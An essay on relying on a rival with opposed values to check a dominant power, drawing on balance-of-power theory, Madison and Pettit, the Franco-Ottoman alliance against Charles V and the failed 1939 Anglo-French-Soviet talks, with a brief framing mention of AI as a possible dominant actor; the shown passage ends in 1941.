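# Rivals with Opposed Values as a Check on a Dominant Power, from Alliances of States to Artificial Intelligence

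## What it means to rely on a rival whose values one rejects

When one state grows strong enough to dominate its neighbours, they commonly look for another power that can restrain it. Sometimes the only candidate is one whose religion, ideology or form of government they reject. Historians and political scientists know this problem mainly from alliances between states, such as the alliance of Britain and the United States with Stalin's Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. People now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI), where the dominant actor might be a company, a state or an AI system.

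Suppose that a small republic borders an empire that may soon be able to annex it. Only one other army in the region could stop the empire, and that army serves a dictatorship that imprisons people for opinions the republic's own ministers hold. Their values are opposed in a strong sense, because each would regard the other's dominance as a serious evil. The republic can accept the dictatorship's help or trust the empire to be gentle. If the help works, it may also leave the dictatorship stronger than before. Without it, the republic may lose its independence, and with that the ability to refuse anything else. Whether it is acceptable to rely on the dictatorship at all is a separate question from whether doing so would protect the republic, or what harm would follow.

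### Balance of power and balance of threat

Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, defined a balance of power as an arrangement in which no state is able "absolutely to predominate and prescribe laws to the others". Friedrich von Gentz, a writer and diplomat of the Napoleonic period, defined it as one in which no state can injure another's independence or essential rights without meeting effective resistance "on some side" and so exposing itself to danger. His definition does not specify who resists or why. Both definitions appear in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1823. The term can also mean the policy of keeping such a balance or, as Christopher McCallion notes in *Grand strategy* (2024), simply the distribution of capabilities among states, even or uneven.

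A state that fears domination can balance, either by building up its own strength or by allying with others. It can also bandwagon, which means joining the stronger side. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that secondary states that are free to choose join the weaker side, because the stronger side threatens them, provided the coalition they form is strong enough to deter an attack. Where bandwagoning prevails, each conquest brings the conqueror new followers, so empires grow easily. They are also fragile, because a small setback can lead many followers to defect.

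Waltz thought that a dominant power's good intentions make little difference. "Unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others," he wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). A powerful state may sincerely believe that it acts for peace and justice, but it defines those words to suit itself, and weaker states must also worry about how it will behave later. He pointed to the coalitions that formed against Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. But he conceded that his theory cannot predict when a balance will return, and that a dominant power may suppress balancing among the states it leads, as he believed the United States had done in Europe.

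On another view, states respond to threat, of which strength is only one part. Stephen Walt, in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), named four sources of threat: power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. His evidence included the two world wars. At the start of the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 per cent of world industrial production, against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria. In the Second, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. These coalitions would be hard to explain if states simply opposed the strongest side.

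The wartime figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they add up the strength of coalitions that had already formed. Even if Germany was weaker than all its enemies combined, it might have beaten them one at a time, and fear of that could have brought them together. Walt's Cold War figures do not have this problem. In 1950 the United States alone produced about 40 per cent of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5 per cent, yet Western Europe sided with the Americans.

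If Waltz is right, the republic should fear the empire whatever the empire's aims. Walt's theory instead requires the republic to compare the threats from the empire and the dictatorship, using the dictatorship's values as evidence of what it intends. Distance and the ability to attack also matter, so a hateful regime on the far side of a mountain range it cannot cross may threaten the republic much less than a milder one at the border.

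Opposed values have not kept states apart as reliably as some governments expected. *The Origins of Alliances* (Walt, 1987) describes how Germany's leaders before 1914 dismissed the possibility that republican France would ally with tsarist Russia, and then that Russia would reach an understanding with Britain. Both happened, partly because of Germany's own conduct. Walt concluded that balancing is far more common than bandwagoning and that ideology is a weaker motive for alignment. Old enmities can still lead a state to side with the dominant power. According to E-International Relations' review of *Bandwagoning in International Relations*, Motin argues that states side with a potential hegemon because of its offensive capabilities, support from another great power, and an existing conflict with a third rival. On this account, a republic already at odds with the dictatorship might submit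 to the empire.

### Leaving a rival alone, cooperating with it, strengthening it

"Relying on" a rival can mean very different things. In the loosest sense, the weaker party leaves the rival alone, or declines to help the dominant actor crush it, because the rival's existence is useful. Walt quotes a French official at the World Bank who, in the first years of the Cold War, credited the communists with doing Europe "a great service" because fear of them made the Americans so eager to help. Someone can reason this way without wishing communism well or giving the communists anything. To justify this kind of reliance, one has to show only that the rival's disappearance would make matters worse and that nobody has a duty to bring it about. Even so, the people who live under the rival's rule may suffer because it survives.

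Cooperation goes further, because the two parties coordinate their actions against the dominant actor. In *Strange Bedfellows* (2010), the political scientist Evan Resnick defined an alliance of convenience as security cooperation between ideological and geopolitical adversaries in response to an overarching third-party threat. He gave the example of American cooperation with Iraq during its war with Iran in the 1980s. A domestic version occurred in Iran in the early 1950s. Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh had little sympathy for the Soviet Union, but according to Walt he sought the support of Iran's communist Tudeh Party to offset British and American pressure. Parties that cooperate share responsibility for what they do together, so a justification must cover the means as well as the goal.

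Strengthening a rival means giving it capacities that it keeps, such as weapons, money, territory or technical knowledge. The justification must consider not only the common danger but also what the rival may later do with those capacities, whether to the giver or to people who had no part in the bargain. This makes strengthening the hardest of the three kinds of reliance to justify, and arguments for the looser kinds are not enough. A rival that is useful at its present strength would not necessarily be more useful if it were stronger, since at some point it would become the new dominant actor.

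In practice, these distinctions become less clear. Two armies that fight the same enemy usually end up sharing intelligence and supplies, and a rival that others leave alone may grow without anyone's help. A government that sets out to cooperate can strengthen its partner without deciding to.

### Why a check may not need shared values

The classic argument that a check can work without virtue is in James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), which defended the proposed Constitution of the United States. Madison thought written limits were not enough to keep the branches of government within bounds. He argued that the Constitution should give the officials of each branch both the legal means and the personal motives to resist encroachment by the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and he described the method as supplying "by opposite and rival interests, the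 defect of better motives".

On this reasoning, a senator who defends the Senate's powers out of vanity protects the citizens about as well as one who does so on principle. He needs only a reason to resist and the means to do it. By the same reasoning, the neighbouring dictatorship could hold back the empire without caring what happens to the republic.

The contemporary philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason to want such a check even when the dominant power is benign. He belongs to the republican tradition, which equates freedom with having no master. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he traced the idea to Rome, where having a *dominus* made a person unfree however kind the *dominus* was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard examples. A slave whose master never interferes with him is still a slave, because the master could start tomorrow.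 A colony that an empire neglects is still subject to it, and becomes freer by winning independence even if its new government makes more laws than the old one did. For Pettit, people are unfree if anyone else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The remedy is to curb the master's power or his subjects' dependence on him, because improving his character would leave that capacity in place.

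Pettit extends the ideal to whole peoples in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), arguing that no people should live under the domination of another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation. If he is right, the fact that a dominant power shares our values is a poor reason to go without a counterweight.

Critics from William Paley in 1785 to several recent philosophers have replied that non-domination is only an obscure name for security against interference. If they are right, the republic might be freer under an empire that could be trusted to leave it alone than between two brutal powers in a standoff. Pettit answers that a kindly master may well offer such security but is still a master. But most people also value being left alone for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people would choose to live under rules, however fair and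 well known, that governed every detail of life.

Pettit's view also gives less support to an unfriendly counterweight than it first appears to. Republican theorists disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Some hold that power is not arbitrary when effective, commonly known rules reliably control it across a wide range of circumstances. Others hold that the people subject to the power must control it themselves. The dictatorship's resistance to the empire meets neither condition, since it lasts only as long as the dictator finds it useful and the republic cannot control him. Because domination comes in degrees, this resistance can reduce the empire's domination of the republic, but it cannot end it, and the dictatorship may also want to dominate the republic.

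### Where the comparison with a constitution breaks down

In Madison's system, a president and a Congress that quarrel are bound by the same constitution, argue before the same courts and ultimately answer to the same public. Madison wrote of the branches' "common dependence on the society" and called dependence on the people the "primary" control on government. Rivalry between the branches was one of the "auxiliary precautions". Rival states have that precaution but lack the primary control, because no common electorate can dismiss either of their governments. They also have no court with power over both to decide their disputes.

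Nathan Wood, in *Republican International Relations*, argues that people can be free from domination internationally only if either all nations are equally powerful, so that none can impose its will on another without penalty, or all come under a global sovereign that protects the weak. A single strong counterweight to a dominant power provides neither. It may match the dominant power, but a small republic relying on it remains weak, and the two powers can collude by agreeing to divide the republic that their rivalry was supposed to protect.

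Madison discussed a role close to the dictatorship's, and he distrusted it. He wrote that one way to shield a minority from an oppressive majority is to create a power independent of the society, such as a hereditary ruler. He called this "a precarious security" because such a power may side with the oppressor or turn on both parties. He also predicted that if Rhode Island stood alone, its warring factions would soon call for such a power themselves. His remedy was a large republic with so many interests and sects that a majority could seldom combine for an unjust purpose. *The Federalist 51* is therefore a better argument for many checks under common rules than for one powerful outsider.

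Madison gave a similar warning about the presidential veto. He wanted to strengthen the weaker executive against the legislature, but he doubted that an absolute veto would be safe or sufficient. A president might not use it firmly enough on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. A foreign counterweight could likewise stand aside when the republic needs it and exploit its position when the republic cannot do without it.

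Shared customs and trade can restrain rival states a little, much as a constitution restrains branches of government. An early text on the balance of power, reproduced in the blog post *IR Folks from Times Past* (2013), describes neighbouring nations joined by commerce as "a kind of community", and Christendom as a sort of general republic. Rivals with opposed values are likely to share the least of this common ground.

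### Three senses of "legitimate"

People who ask whether a hostile rival is a legitimate counterweight may be asking about law, about morality, or about consent.

An arrangement is lawful if existing treaties, constitutions and statutes, such as those on secrecy or exports, permit it. The text in *IR Folks from Times Past* sets conditions of this kind. Neighbours have "an undoubted right" to unite against a power that is outgrowing them all, but the danger must be real and pressing, and the league must be defensive, with limits that keep it from destroying the power it was formed only to restrain.

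An arrangement is morally permissible if the reasons for it justify the harm it does. The rival's claims count here as well as the republic's. Pettit holds that only representative states have a valid claim not to be dominated by others. Dorothea Gädeke disputes this in *The Domination of States* (2016). She argues that anyone who dominates a state, even an unrepresentative one, also dominates its people in their fundamental power to constitute their own political order. If she is right, the dictatorship's subjects have a stake in keeping the empire out, however badly their rulers treat them.

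An arrangement may also be acceptable or unacceptable to the people it affects, depending on who they are, what they knew and whether anyone asked them. A parliament might lawfully vote to arm the dictatorship, for reasons many moralists would accept, even though the people oppressed with those arms would never have agreed. Conversely, a government might break its own law to send help, and the people it rescues might be grateful.

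### Five questions for any such arrangement

These distinctions lead to five questions, which apply to an alliance of kings as well as to a contest between AI companies.

1. How grave was the domination that the weaker party feared, and how likely? A mild domination may be nearly certain and a terrible one remote. Walt's four sources of threat help with the estimate, since strength alone says little about either.

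2. Did the rival in fact restrain the dominant actor? The test is what would have happened without the rival, and a dominant power's decline does not settle it. Waltz observed that such powers also weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks beyond their borders.

3. What did the weaker party hand to the rival, and could it take it back? Troops can go home and subsidies can stop. Territory is hard to recover, and technical knowledge is harder still.

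4. Who bore the cost, and had they any say? Those who strike the bargain are often not the ones who live with its results.

5. Did the arrangement end when the danger did? By Waltz's count, the last four grand coalitions, two against Napoleon and one in each world war, all collapsed after victory. NATO, an alliance led by a liberal democracy, outlived the Soviet threat because, in his view, the United States wanted it to. An alliance can also end on time and leave the former partner holding everything it gained.

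## France and the Ottoman Empire against Charles V, 1525 to 1544

In the sixteenth century, Francis I of France allied with the Ottoman sultan Suleiman the Magnificent against Charles V, the Habsburg ruler of Spain and the Holy Roman Empire. Francis, who held the title of Most Christian King, had joined a Muslim ruler whom most of Christian Europe regarded as its common enemy to fight a fellow Catholic. Earlier Christian rulers had made similar alliances, but none had caused such a long public argument about its legitimacy.

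Charles inherited most of his power. He received the Low Countries, Franche-Comté, Spain, Naples, Sicily and the Austrian lands, though he passed the Austrian lands to his younger brother Ferdinand. In 1519 the German electors chose him as emperor. Habsburg territory now bordered France to the south, the north and much of the east. This encirclement threatened Francis, but he also claimed Milan and Naples for himself and had invaded Italy to pursue these claims.

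### From Pavia to the failed campaign of 1537

On 24 February 1525 Charles's troops routed the French at Pavia in northern Italy and captured Francis. To get out of prison in Madrid, he signed a treaty giving up Burgundy and his Italian claims, then repudiated it once he was free. By then the French had asked the sultan, Suleiman, for help. Francis's mother, Louise of Savoy, sent an envoy soon after the battle, but he disappeared in Bosnia. A second envoy, John Frangipani, reached Constantinople with secret letters asking Suleiman to free the king and attack the Habsburgs.

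Suleiman replied in February 1526. After a long list of his titles, he told Francis that it was not astonishing for emperors to be defeated and captured, and added, "Take courage then, and be not dismayed." He put no specific promise in writing and left the envoy to report the rest.

In August 1526 Suleiman destroyed the Hungarian army at Mohács, and King Louis II of Hungary died in the rout. Many writers have blamed Francis I of France for the invasion. Witzel (1986), in *The Franco-Ottoman Alliance of the 16th Century*, calls this a misconception that comes from judging the king morally. The order of events partly supports this view. Suleiman had taken Belgrade, the fortress that guarded the way into Hungary, in 1521, four years before anyone in France asked for his help. The French appeal may have encouraged him, but he would probably have marched anyway. His victory did not weaken the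 Habsburgs at first, because Louis had no children, and the Bohemian estates and a party of Hungarian nobles elected Charles's brother Ferdinand to succeed him.

Other Hungarian nobles had chosen John Zápolya, who accepted Suleiman's overlordship to keep Ferdinand out. Francis allied with Zápolya in 1528, and in 1529 Suleiman besieged Vienna without success. In 1531 Francis told the Venetian ambassador that he wished to see the Turk powerful and ready for war in order "to weaken the power of the emperor, to compel him to make major expenses". He did not wish it for the Turk's own sake, he said, since the Turk was an infidel.

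Open cooperation began a few years later. Suleiman sent Francis 100,000 gold pieces in 1533 to help him build a coalition against Charles, and in 1535 Francis asked for a million ducats more. In February 1536 his ambassador, Jean de La Forêt, negotiated trading privileges at Constantinople modeled on those Venice and Genoa had enjoyed, although the Ottomans seem not to have ratified them until 1569. The two rulers also formed a military alliance that year.

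France and the Ottomans planned to attack Italy from both ends in 1537. Francis was to invade the north with 50,000 men while the Ottomans crossed from Albania and invaded the south. An Ottoman force landed in Apulia in late July, and Barbarossa, the sultan's admiral, carried off about 10,000 people from around Otranto as slaves. Francis attacked the Netherlands instead and did not enter Italy until October, long after the Ottomans had left. In June 1538 he made a truce with Charles and agreed to help drive the Ottomans out of Hungary.

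### Nice, Toulon and the Peace of Crépy

In July 1541, during the truce, imperial troops murdered Antonio Rincón and Cesare Fregoso, envoys whom Francis had sent in disguise across Milanese territory to seek alliances with the Ottomans and Venice. Francis declared war a year later and gave the murders as one of his main reasons.

According to History Today's *An Ottoman Winter in Toulon*, the French ambassador Antoine Escalin des Aimars negotiated terms in 1542 that required the sultan to send more than 100 galleys and France to contribute 40, attack Flanders and harass the Spanish coast. The Ottoman fleet was too late for that year's campaign and arrived in the summer of 1543, after sacking Reggio in southern Italy.

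On 6 August about 110 Ottoman and 50 French galleys anchored near Nice, which belonged to the duke of Savoy. Barbarossa had some 30,000 men. The town fell on 22 August, but the citadel held out until a Habsburg relief force arrived on 8 September. On 6 September Barbarossa had threatened to leave unless the French resupplied him, so Francis gave him the port of Toulon for the winter and ordered all residents except heads of households to leave. The Ottomans stayed for about eight months, used the cathedral as a mosque and raided the Spanish and Italian coasts.

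What happened to captives in Toulon is uncertain. *A masterclass in justification*, a study of the propaganda of these years, reports that cardinals described Christian slaves on sale in the town's markets, but these cardinals favoured Charles, so their word is not strong evidence. Witzel rejects as unsubstantiated a modern version of the story, in which the Turks raided French villages for galley slaves and sold them in Toulon, and says it contradicts contemporary accounts. There is better evidence for the captives taken on Barbarossa's voyage home. He left in May 1544, after Francis had paid him 800,000 écus, and took about 6,000 people from the Tuscan coast and the island of Lipari. Five French galleys sailed with him as far as Sicily.

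That summer Charles and Henry VIII of England both invaded France. Francis asked for peace, and Charles, who was close to bankruptcy, accepted. In the Peace of Crépy of September 1544, Francis and Charles promised each other perpetual friendship and agreed to drive out the Turks.

### What the alliance did to Habsburg power

Francis had good reason to fear Charles, though perhaps not as much as he claimed. In 1525 Charles demanded Burgundy and an end to French ambitions in Italy. These terms would have left France smaller and weaker but still in existence. Smaller states had more to fear. French envoys told the Venetians that if France fell, all Italy would be subject to the emperor, and some Italians agreed that the danger was real. Ferrante Gonzaga, one of Charles's own commanders, warned him that a war on France would bring accusations of hegemony and lead other states to take sides for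 the sake of balance.

The alliance failed as a joint military enterprise, and Francis never recovered Milan. In 1543 Charles defeated the duke of Cleves, France's ally on the lower Rhine, while the French and Ottoman fleets were busy at Nice. A year later he invaded France. *A masterclass in justification* argues that Francis lacked both money and a sound strategy, and that Suleiman was right to think he had wasted his resources in 1543. Both sides found that they did better fighting separately.

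The alliance's indirect effects were larger than its direct ones. At the peace of Cambrai in August 1529, Charles stopped pressing for Burgundy while an Ottoman army was advancing on Vienna. In 1544 he had to offer the Protestant princes of Germany a halt to religious persecution in return for help against France, and promise them help against Suleiman afterwards. Once he had peace with France and a truce with the sultan, he attacked the Protestants and defeated them in 1547. The timing suggests that war on two fronts had kept him from attacking them sooner.

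It is harder to say how much of this pressure was due to the alliance, because Suleiman had his own quarrel with the Habsburgs over Hungary and the Mediterranean. Witzel regards the alliance as a deliberate policy of containment, which drew in other states and produced the first modern European balance of power. On Witzel's account, neither France nor the Ottomans went to war with the Habsburgs after 1525 without first seeking the other's goodwill. That shows they consulted each other, but Suleiman might have gone to war even if Francis had never written to him.

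France gave the Ottomans little that it could not take back. Barbarossa left Toulon, and an artillery unit Francis sent to the Ottoman army in Hungary was too small to alter the balance there. Their political gain was harder to reverse. Witzel argues that the alliance turned the Ottoman Empire from an outside menace into an accepted member of the European system of states.

The people who suffered most had no part in the alliance. Ferdinand and the Ottomans fought over Hungary, and in 1541 Suleiman annexed Buda and much of the centre of the country. France was at most partly responsible for this. Ferdinand's attacks had helped to push Zápolya's party into allying with Suleiman, as Pope Paul III pointed out in 1542, and some Hungarians preferred an Ottoman protectorate to a Habsburg king. Francis's responsibility is clearer on the Italian coast. At his request, Suleiman ordered the fleet to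 spare the lands of the pope and of France's allies, and it left the papal lands alone when it anchored off Ostia, near Rome, in June 1543. Since Francis could protect villages on the papal coast, he had some influence over which other villages Barbarossa burned.

The alliance survived the Peace of Crépy. When war resumed in 1552, France again fought alongside the sultan. The two powers continued to cooperate on and off until Napoleon invaded Egypt in 1798, long after Charles V had ceased to be a threat.

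### The doctrine of the impious alliance

Under Christian law, Francis's alliance with the Ottomans was an *impium foedus*, or impious alliance, meaning a military or political alliance between a Christian ruler and infidels. *Les traités d'alliance avec les infidèles* (Distefano, 2011) traces the doctrine to Pope John VIII, who tried in the late ninth century to stop the cities of southern Italy from allying with their Muslim neighbours.

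In his second letter to the Corinthians, Paul tells individual Christians not to put themselves under the same yoke as unbelievers. John applied this rule to states. He argued that Christian communities together formed the mystical body of Christ, so a ruler who joined infidels against other Christians wounded that body. Such an alliance was a crime, cut the ruler off from the body, and had no legal force. The ban extended to promises to stand aside while infidels fought other Christians, because these broke the duty of mutual aid, but not to peace treaties, which popes expected Christians to keep.

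Rulers often ignored the doctrine. Naples called in the Muslims of Sicily against the prince of Benevento in 836, and their league survived until 900 despite papal excommunications. In 1229 the emperor Frederick II obtained Jerusalem from al-Kamil, the sultan of Egypt, in return for promises that included not helping any Christian force against the sultan. Pope Gregory IX denounced the treaty, then told the patriarch of Jerusalem the next year to comply with it. The papacy also excused seeking Muslim help when it needed to. In the 1490s Alexander VI defended the king of Naples for seeking Turkish help against an invasion by the king of France.

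Muslim rulers had a similar problem. In 1148 the Christian king of Sicily demanded troops from the prince of Mahdia, in what is now Tunisia, to fight another Muslim. The prince complained that agreeing would mean making an unlawful alliance with infidels, but that if he refused, the Sicilians could accuse him of breaking their treaty.

Distefano argues that such alliances were still valid. Latin Christendom was one of three legal communities around the Mediterranean, along with Byzantium and the Islamic world, and all three accepted that agreements must be kept. The ban on impious alliances could therefore be at most a regional rule, which did not release a Christian ruler from his word to a Muslim one. This is a persuasive account of why the treaties were binding, but it does not show that making them was right, since a promise can be binding even if it was wrong to make it.

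### Accusations and defences

In August 1542 Charles made his case against Francis in an open letter to Pope Paul III, which his officials published in several languages. He argued that the Turks were the common enemy of Christendom and that Francis had asked them to attack Christians. He blamed French policy for the fall of Buda and for keeping him from campaigning in Hungary, and said the pope had a duty to declare war on France. His representatives told the German princes that Francis and Suleiman were one and the same.

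Francis replied in print in 1543. He argued that peoples of different faiths have a natural right to communicate with one another, and that the Turks' religion did not deprive them of the rights that belong to all human beings. He said his friendship with the sultan also helped Christians, since it allowed him to protect the holy places in Jerusalem. He added that Suleiman had been content with a protectorate in Hungary, where Christians could live in peace, until the Habsburgs provoked him by trying to seize the country.

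Francis conceded in the letter that calling on Suleiman to attack Christendom would be a grievous sin, and denied having done so. The denial was plainly untrue, since the sultan's fleet was then coming at his request. Francis added that it would also be a serious mistake, because so strong an ally might force him to take orders from a Muslim ruler, with no means of escape. Whatever his purpose in writing this, it is a sensible warning to any state that relies on a counterweight stronger than itself.

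After the siege of Nice, Francis needed a bolder defence of the Ottoman alliance than his earlier excuses. In a speech prepared for the Venetian Senate, his envoy Jean de Montluc used many examples from the Bible and history to argue that it is lawful and even praiseworthy for a sovereign to ally with people of another faith in self-defence. He said that the Ottoman fleet had spared Venice, Genoa, Siena and the papal states, and had behaved better than Charles's soldiers.

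Both kinds of argument depended on the claim that France was acting in self-defence. The historian Paolo Giovio thought that need almost excused Francis, because neither Venice nor the pope would help him contain Charles. But Francis was also demanding Milan, Naples and parts of the Low Countries, and by 1543 he had driven his uncle, the duke of Savoy, out of his lands. Need is a weaker excuse for using an ally's help to take Nice than it might be for using that help to hold Paris.

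Pope Paul III would not condemn France's alliance with the Ottomans. He said at first that the Church does not judge hidden things and that nobody had proved a joint campaign was coming. He added that Charles, Ferdinand and the king of Poland had all negotiated with Suleiman, so if he condemned one ruler he would have to condemn them all. He also feared that Francis, if driven to despair, would take France out of the Catholic Church. Paul was secretly working to build an Italian league against the Habsburgs, so his restraint was not impartial.

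Charles made compromises too. In February 1543 he allied with Henry VIII, whom the Church had excommunicated, and promised to defend him against any attack, even one by the pope. Paul condemned the treaty at once. He thought heretics were worse than infidels, because infidels had never known the true God. Charles told the pope that he had been left to fight alone and would do whatever was necessary. Francis gave much the same excuse for his dealings with the sultan. Charles wrote privately to his son that he was risking his life, money and reputation, and perhaps his soul.

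Charles had also looked for a Muslim ally against Suleiman. Shah Ismail of Persia wrote to him in 1523 to propose coordinated attacks on the Ottomans, and Persian envoys reached him in Spain in March 1524. Distefano describes Charles's treaty with Persia as a countermeasure to France's treaty with the Ottomans, but these contacts began before the battle of Pavia, when Francis did not yet need Suleiman. Little came of them. In February 1529 Charles sent another appeal to Ismail, who had died five years earlier. By the time his ambassador reached Persia, an Uzbek attack had forced the new shah, Tahmasp, to make peace with the Ottomans. War between Persia and the Ottomans broke out again in 1532 and repeatedly drew Suleiman away from Europe. This helped Charles, although he had not managed to direct Persia's actions.

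French writers used Charles's approaches to Persia to accuse him of hypocrisy. The comparison is inexact, because Charles wanted one Muslim power to fight another, while the old doctrine mainly concerned rulers who brought infidels in against Christians. The French had a stronger case in his offer to pay Suleiman tribute for Hungary and his alliance with an excommunicated king to invade a Catholic country.

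Historians disagree about how much the alliance shocked people at the time. Christine Isom-Verhaaren, among others, thinks later writers exaggerated the scandal. Distefano likewise finds no enormous outcry, arguing that the Reformation had already destroyed the idea of a single Christian commonwealth, and Witzel blames Christian and liberal prejudice for much of the later indignation. But Giovio warned Francis that Italians would be disgusted to see turbans among the crosses, and after the winter in Toulon the French chronicler Martin du Bellay, who was close to these events, left the alliance almost entirely out of his account. *A masterclass in justification* also notes that both camps called such alliances dishonourable but avoided words like "unholy", which their opponents could have turned against them. Rulers were no longer bound by the old rule in practice, but breaking it in public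 still did some damage to their reputations.

### With whom one may ally, and against what one may act

The quarrel between Charles and Francis mixed two independent questions: whether a ruler may ally with people of another religion, and what a powerful neighbour must have done before anyone may use force against him. A league of Catholics would be unjust if it attacked a harmless neighbour, and a war of self-defence does not become aggression because a Muslim fleet joins it. Three jurists of the next two centuries answered these questions differently.

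Alberico Gentili, an Italian Protestant who taught law at Oxford, was the most willing to allow force against a rising power. In *De Iure Belli* (1598) he argued that nobody has to wait for a blow before defending himself, because a probable danger can justify defence as well as a present one. He also argued that it is easier to prevent a ruler from becoming too strong than to bring him down afterwards. He concluded that states may go to war to stop another power from dominating them, and he thought that both the Ottomans and the Spanish threatened to do so. In *Political Theory and Jurisprudence in Gentili's De Iure Belli* (2005), Panizza traces his differences with Catholic theologians to a humanist tradition of thinking about politics and war.

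Gentili required, however, that fear rest on more than suspicion, and he denied that great power was a sufficient cause for war, for instance when a prince had gained it by succession or election. That exception fits Charles closely. To justify a war on Gentili's terms, Francis would have needed to show from Charles's conduct that Charles meant to use the Habsburg lands to dominate others. The extent of those lands would not have been enough.

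Gentili was less liberal about the choice of allies. He wrote that "you cannot trust the Infidels", because they scorned every custom and law of war. As Distefano reads him, he still held that the duty to keep agreements applied to treaties with infidels, though not to treaties with heretics.

In *The Law of War and Peace* (1625), the Dutch writer Hugo Grotius took nearly the opposite positions. He held that a war is just only if it responds to an injury that someone has committed or is about to commit. A neighbour injures no one by growing stronger, and the possibility that he may attack one day gives no right to attack him first. Complete security is impossible, so people must guard against uncertain dangers with precautions that harm nobody. Fear of a growing power may affect whether people fight a war that is already just for some other reason, but it cannot make the war just. The same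 disagreement between Grotius and Gentili appears in modern arguments for preventive sabotage.

Grotius accepted treaties with infidels much more readily. He wrote that all human beings have the right to make agreements, whatever their religion. But he advised Christians to avoid any alliance that would greatly increase the power of infidels, except in extreme necessity. *Grotius's Doctrine of Alliances with Infidels and the Idea of Respublica Christiana* finds that he cared more about Christian nations acting together against the enemies of Christendom, which he regarded as a moral and legal obligation, than about defending such treaties.

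When Francis declared war in 1542, he at least gave the kind of reason Grotius accepts, since he complained that envoys had been murdered and that Charles was withholding lands from him. Montluc's warning that Charles wanted to dominate Italy would not have justified war without some injury. By Grotius's standard, the alliance itself would have been lawful but probably unwise, given how much of Hungary Suleiman had already taken.

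Vattel took a middle position in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He agreed with Grotius that a neighbour's growth is not in itself a reason for war. But he thought that when a strong state has also shown injustice or a desire to rule others, its neighbours may demand guarantees before it is too late. If it wrongs one of them, the rest may join the victim and reduce its power. Vattel preferred confederacies to cutting states down to equal size, which would require injustice and violence. In a confederacy, weaker states could together hold a powerful state in check without attacking it first.

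Vattel wrote that the older question of whether one may ally with people of a different religion was superfluous in his century, because peoples deal with one another as human beings and not as Christians or Muslims. A pact by which Suleiman promised to help if Charles invaded France would have satisfied him on both counts. The campaign of 1543 is harder to defend on his terms, because its main operation was an attack on one of the last towns left to the duke of Savoy, whose other lands Francis had already seized.

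## Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union against Germany, 1939 to 1945

Suleiman already had his own quarrel with the Habsburgs when Francis I asked him for help, but Britain and France could not count on a similar quarrel when they sought Joseph Stalin's help against Adolf Hitler in 1939. Communists and Nazis had denounced each other for years, but the Soviet Union had no border with Germany, and Stalin could stay out of a war. He came to terms with Hitler instead of joining Britain and France. Britain, and later the United States, gained the Soviet Union as an ally only because Hitler invaded it in June 1941.

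### The talks that failed in 1939

In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. According to the Presidential Library's *1939*, a Russian state collection, Moscow then proposed a conference with Britain, France, Poland, Romania and Turkey. Britain suggested instead that four of these powers jointly promise to consult one another about any aggression. Poland did not want to cooperate with Moscow, and neither proposal was adopted. At the end of the month Britain promised to defend Poland, although it had no way of getting an army there.

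Talks about a full alliance dragged on from April to August. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, distrusted Stalin's motives and doubted the strength of the Red Army, which had just lost many of its senior officers in Stalin's purges. The British and French military missions travelled by slow ship and reached Moscow on 11 August. The British had instructions to take their time, and their leader, Admiral Reginald Drax, had brought no written authority to sign anything.

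On 14 August Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet defence commissar, asked whether Poland and Romania would let the Red Army cross their territory to reach the Germans. The missions could not answer for Poland, and Poland refused. The French ambassador in Moscow blamed the Poles for the collapse of the talks, according to a telegram from the American ambassador, Laurence Steinhardt, that reached the Secretary of State on 23 August. A few days later *Anglo-French Rebuff*, a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, carried a statement in which Voroshilov gave the same explanation. He said that Soviet troops could help only if they could cross Poland to reach the aggressor.

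Both men had a motive for blaming Poland, since one's government had failed to get an alliance and the other's had just signed with Hitler. The British government drafted a white paper on the talks but never published it. Carley (2020) re-examines in *Fiasco* whether Moscow was to blame, using Soviet foreign ministry files that became available only after the early 1990s. The political scientist Mark Haas puts much of the blame on British and French conservatives' fear of communism.

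Poland's refusal was reasonable given what its leaders knew. Russia had ruled much of the country until the First World War, and the Red Army had come close to taking Warsaw in 1920. Marshal Edward Śmigły-Rydz, the Polish commander, reportedly told the French that Poland risked losing its liberty to the Germans but its soul to the Russians. Britain and France wanted the Soviet Union as a counterweight, but its army could reach Germany only by crossing a third country, so the Poles would have carried most of the risk. They could refuse only because the talks took place before any army had moved.

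On 23 August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact. A secret protocol divided Poland between them and assigned Finland, Estonia and Latvia to the Soviet sphere. Lithuania was added a month later. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and Soviet troops entered from the east on 17 September. By early October Red Army and German officers were discussing which troops should withdraw to which side of the new border, according to documents in the Presidential Library. The Soviet Union also sold Germany grain, oil and metals until Germany invaded it in 1941.

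Madison's checks require a motive to resist as well as the means. In 1939 Hitler could change Stalin's motive by offering him territory, while Britain and France could offer only a share in a dangerous war. A rival whose values are opposed to those of both sides may find it as easy to join the dominant power as to oppose it.

### Churchill's reasons and American doubts

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Winston Churchill, who had replaced Chamberlain as prime minister a year earlier, promised Britain's help in a broadcast that evening. He said that "no one has been a more consistent opponent of Communism than I have" and that he took back nothing he had said about it. But he considered the Nazi regime worse than any other in its cruelty and aggression. His second reason for helping did not depend on his view of communism. He argued that Hitler wanted to defeat Russia in order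 to turn his full strength on Britain afterwards, so Russia's danger was also Britain's.

In July 1941 Britain and the Soviet Union promised to help each other and not to make a separate peace with Germany. The second promise mattered at least as much as the first, because Hitler and Stalin had made a pact in 1939, and another would have left Britain to face Germany with few allies.

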